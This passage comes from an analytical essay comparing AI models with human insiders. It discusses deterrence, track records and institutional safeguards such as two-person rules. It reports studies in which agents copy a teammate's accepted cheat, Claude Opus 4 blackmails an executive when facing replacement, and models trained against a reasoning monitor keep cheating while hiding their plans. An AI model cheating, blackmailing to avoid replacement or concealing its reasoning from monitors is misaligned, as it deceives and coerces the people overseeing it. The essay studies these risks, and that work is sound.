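A developer can retrain a model or shut it down, but no one knows whether that prospect deters the model as prison deters many thieves. Vaid's experiments hint that penalties might work. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the shared file added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This result doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reversal.

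Threats might also make matters worse. In a version of the blackmail scenario with no conflict of goals, the prospect of replacement alone led Claude Opus 4 to blackmail the executive in 86% of runs. The company was going to replace the model however it behaved, so the scenario did not test deterrence. The model's position resembled that of an employee who has already lost the job and has little reason to hold back.

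Punishment during training carries a different risk, because it can teach a model to hide its intentions. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models when a monitor caught them planning to cheat in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down their plans. A warning may also make a human thief more careful, but it doesn't directly alter the thief's brain the way training alters a model.

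A model can build a long record of good conduct more easily than a person can. A popular model may handle 150 million requests in a few days, whereas the virus laboratory would have needed 30,000 years to record that many honest uses. But most of those requests give the model no opportunity to do serious harm. They are also far from independent trials, because every copy has the same weights and a situation that would make one copy defect could make them all defect.

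A record also loses relevance when circumstances change. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but most cheated once they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Their solo record would have been a poor basis for assigning them to teams. Developers also release new models every few months, and each is in some respects a new candidate. Anthropic's Risk Report argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment less likely in the current ones. That experience is reasonable evidence if the training methods are similar, but it is weaker evidence than the current models' own record.

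A human insider can be in only one place and has to sleep, but a model can run as thousands of copies. Limits on what one person can do therefore apply to a model only if developers build equivalents, such as spending caps or slow network connections.

### Setting a bound for AI

The critics of the disputed standard are right that it requires something no human institution provides. Banks and nuclear forces plan for a bounded adversary, whereas premise 1 sets no bound. If the standard were a condition for using any AI at all, it would rule out the insurer's letter-writing model as well as the water-treatment model.

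Where one betrayal would be catastrophic, institutions make people work under safeguards designed for a traitor. Human practice therefore doesn't support the critics' view that good behaviour is enough for AI because it is enough for people. No one expects an employer's hiring method to be safe even with the worst candidate who could pass the interview. Employers get much of their assurance from the safeguards around the employee, and the same is possible for AI.

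The bound would have to be different for models. A two-person rule relies on the fact that colleagues seldom defect together. Copies of a model may well do so, and the Claude judges suggest that related models might too. A cautious developer should therefore treat all copies of a model, and perhaps all the models from one company, as a single insider who could defect everywhere at once. That is stricter than a two-person rule, but it is similar to the assumption behind the American coded lock. The assumption is still bounded because the developer can rely on people, physical devices and independently built software that the models do not control.

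It also depends on what the models can do. Two missile officers have roughly equal abilities, so one can usually understand what the other is doing. A model much more capable than the people and programs checking it may find a way past them that nobody planned for. The Risk Report's argument about misalignment begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that claim will need fresh evidence for each new model. Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has hidden misalignment that affects everything it does.

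The two sides disagree least about jobs where limits can hold. A critic could accept Christiano's "plausible story" test for a model with irreversible powers and still let staff write letters with a model they are less sure of.

Their disagreement matters most if developers let a model run its own safeguards, or if the model becomes too capable for anyone to check. Then nearly all the assurance would have to come from evidence that the model itself is aligned, and a demand close to premise 1 would be much harder to dismiss. The nearest human case is the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. Voters can at least replace a president after four years, but they might have no comparable way to remove a model that controlled its own safeguards.
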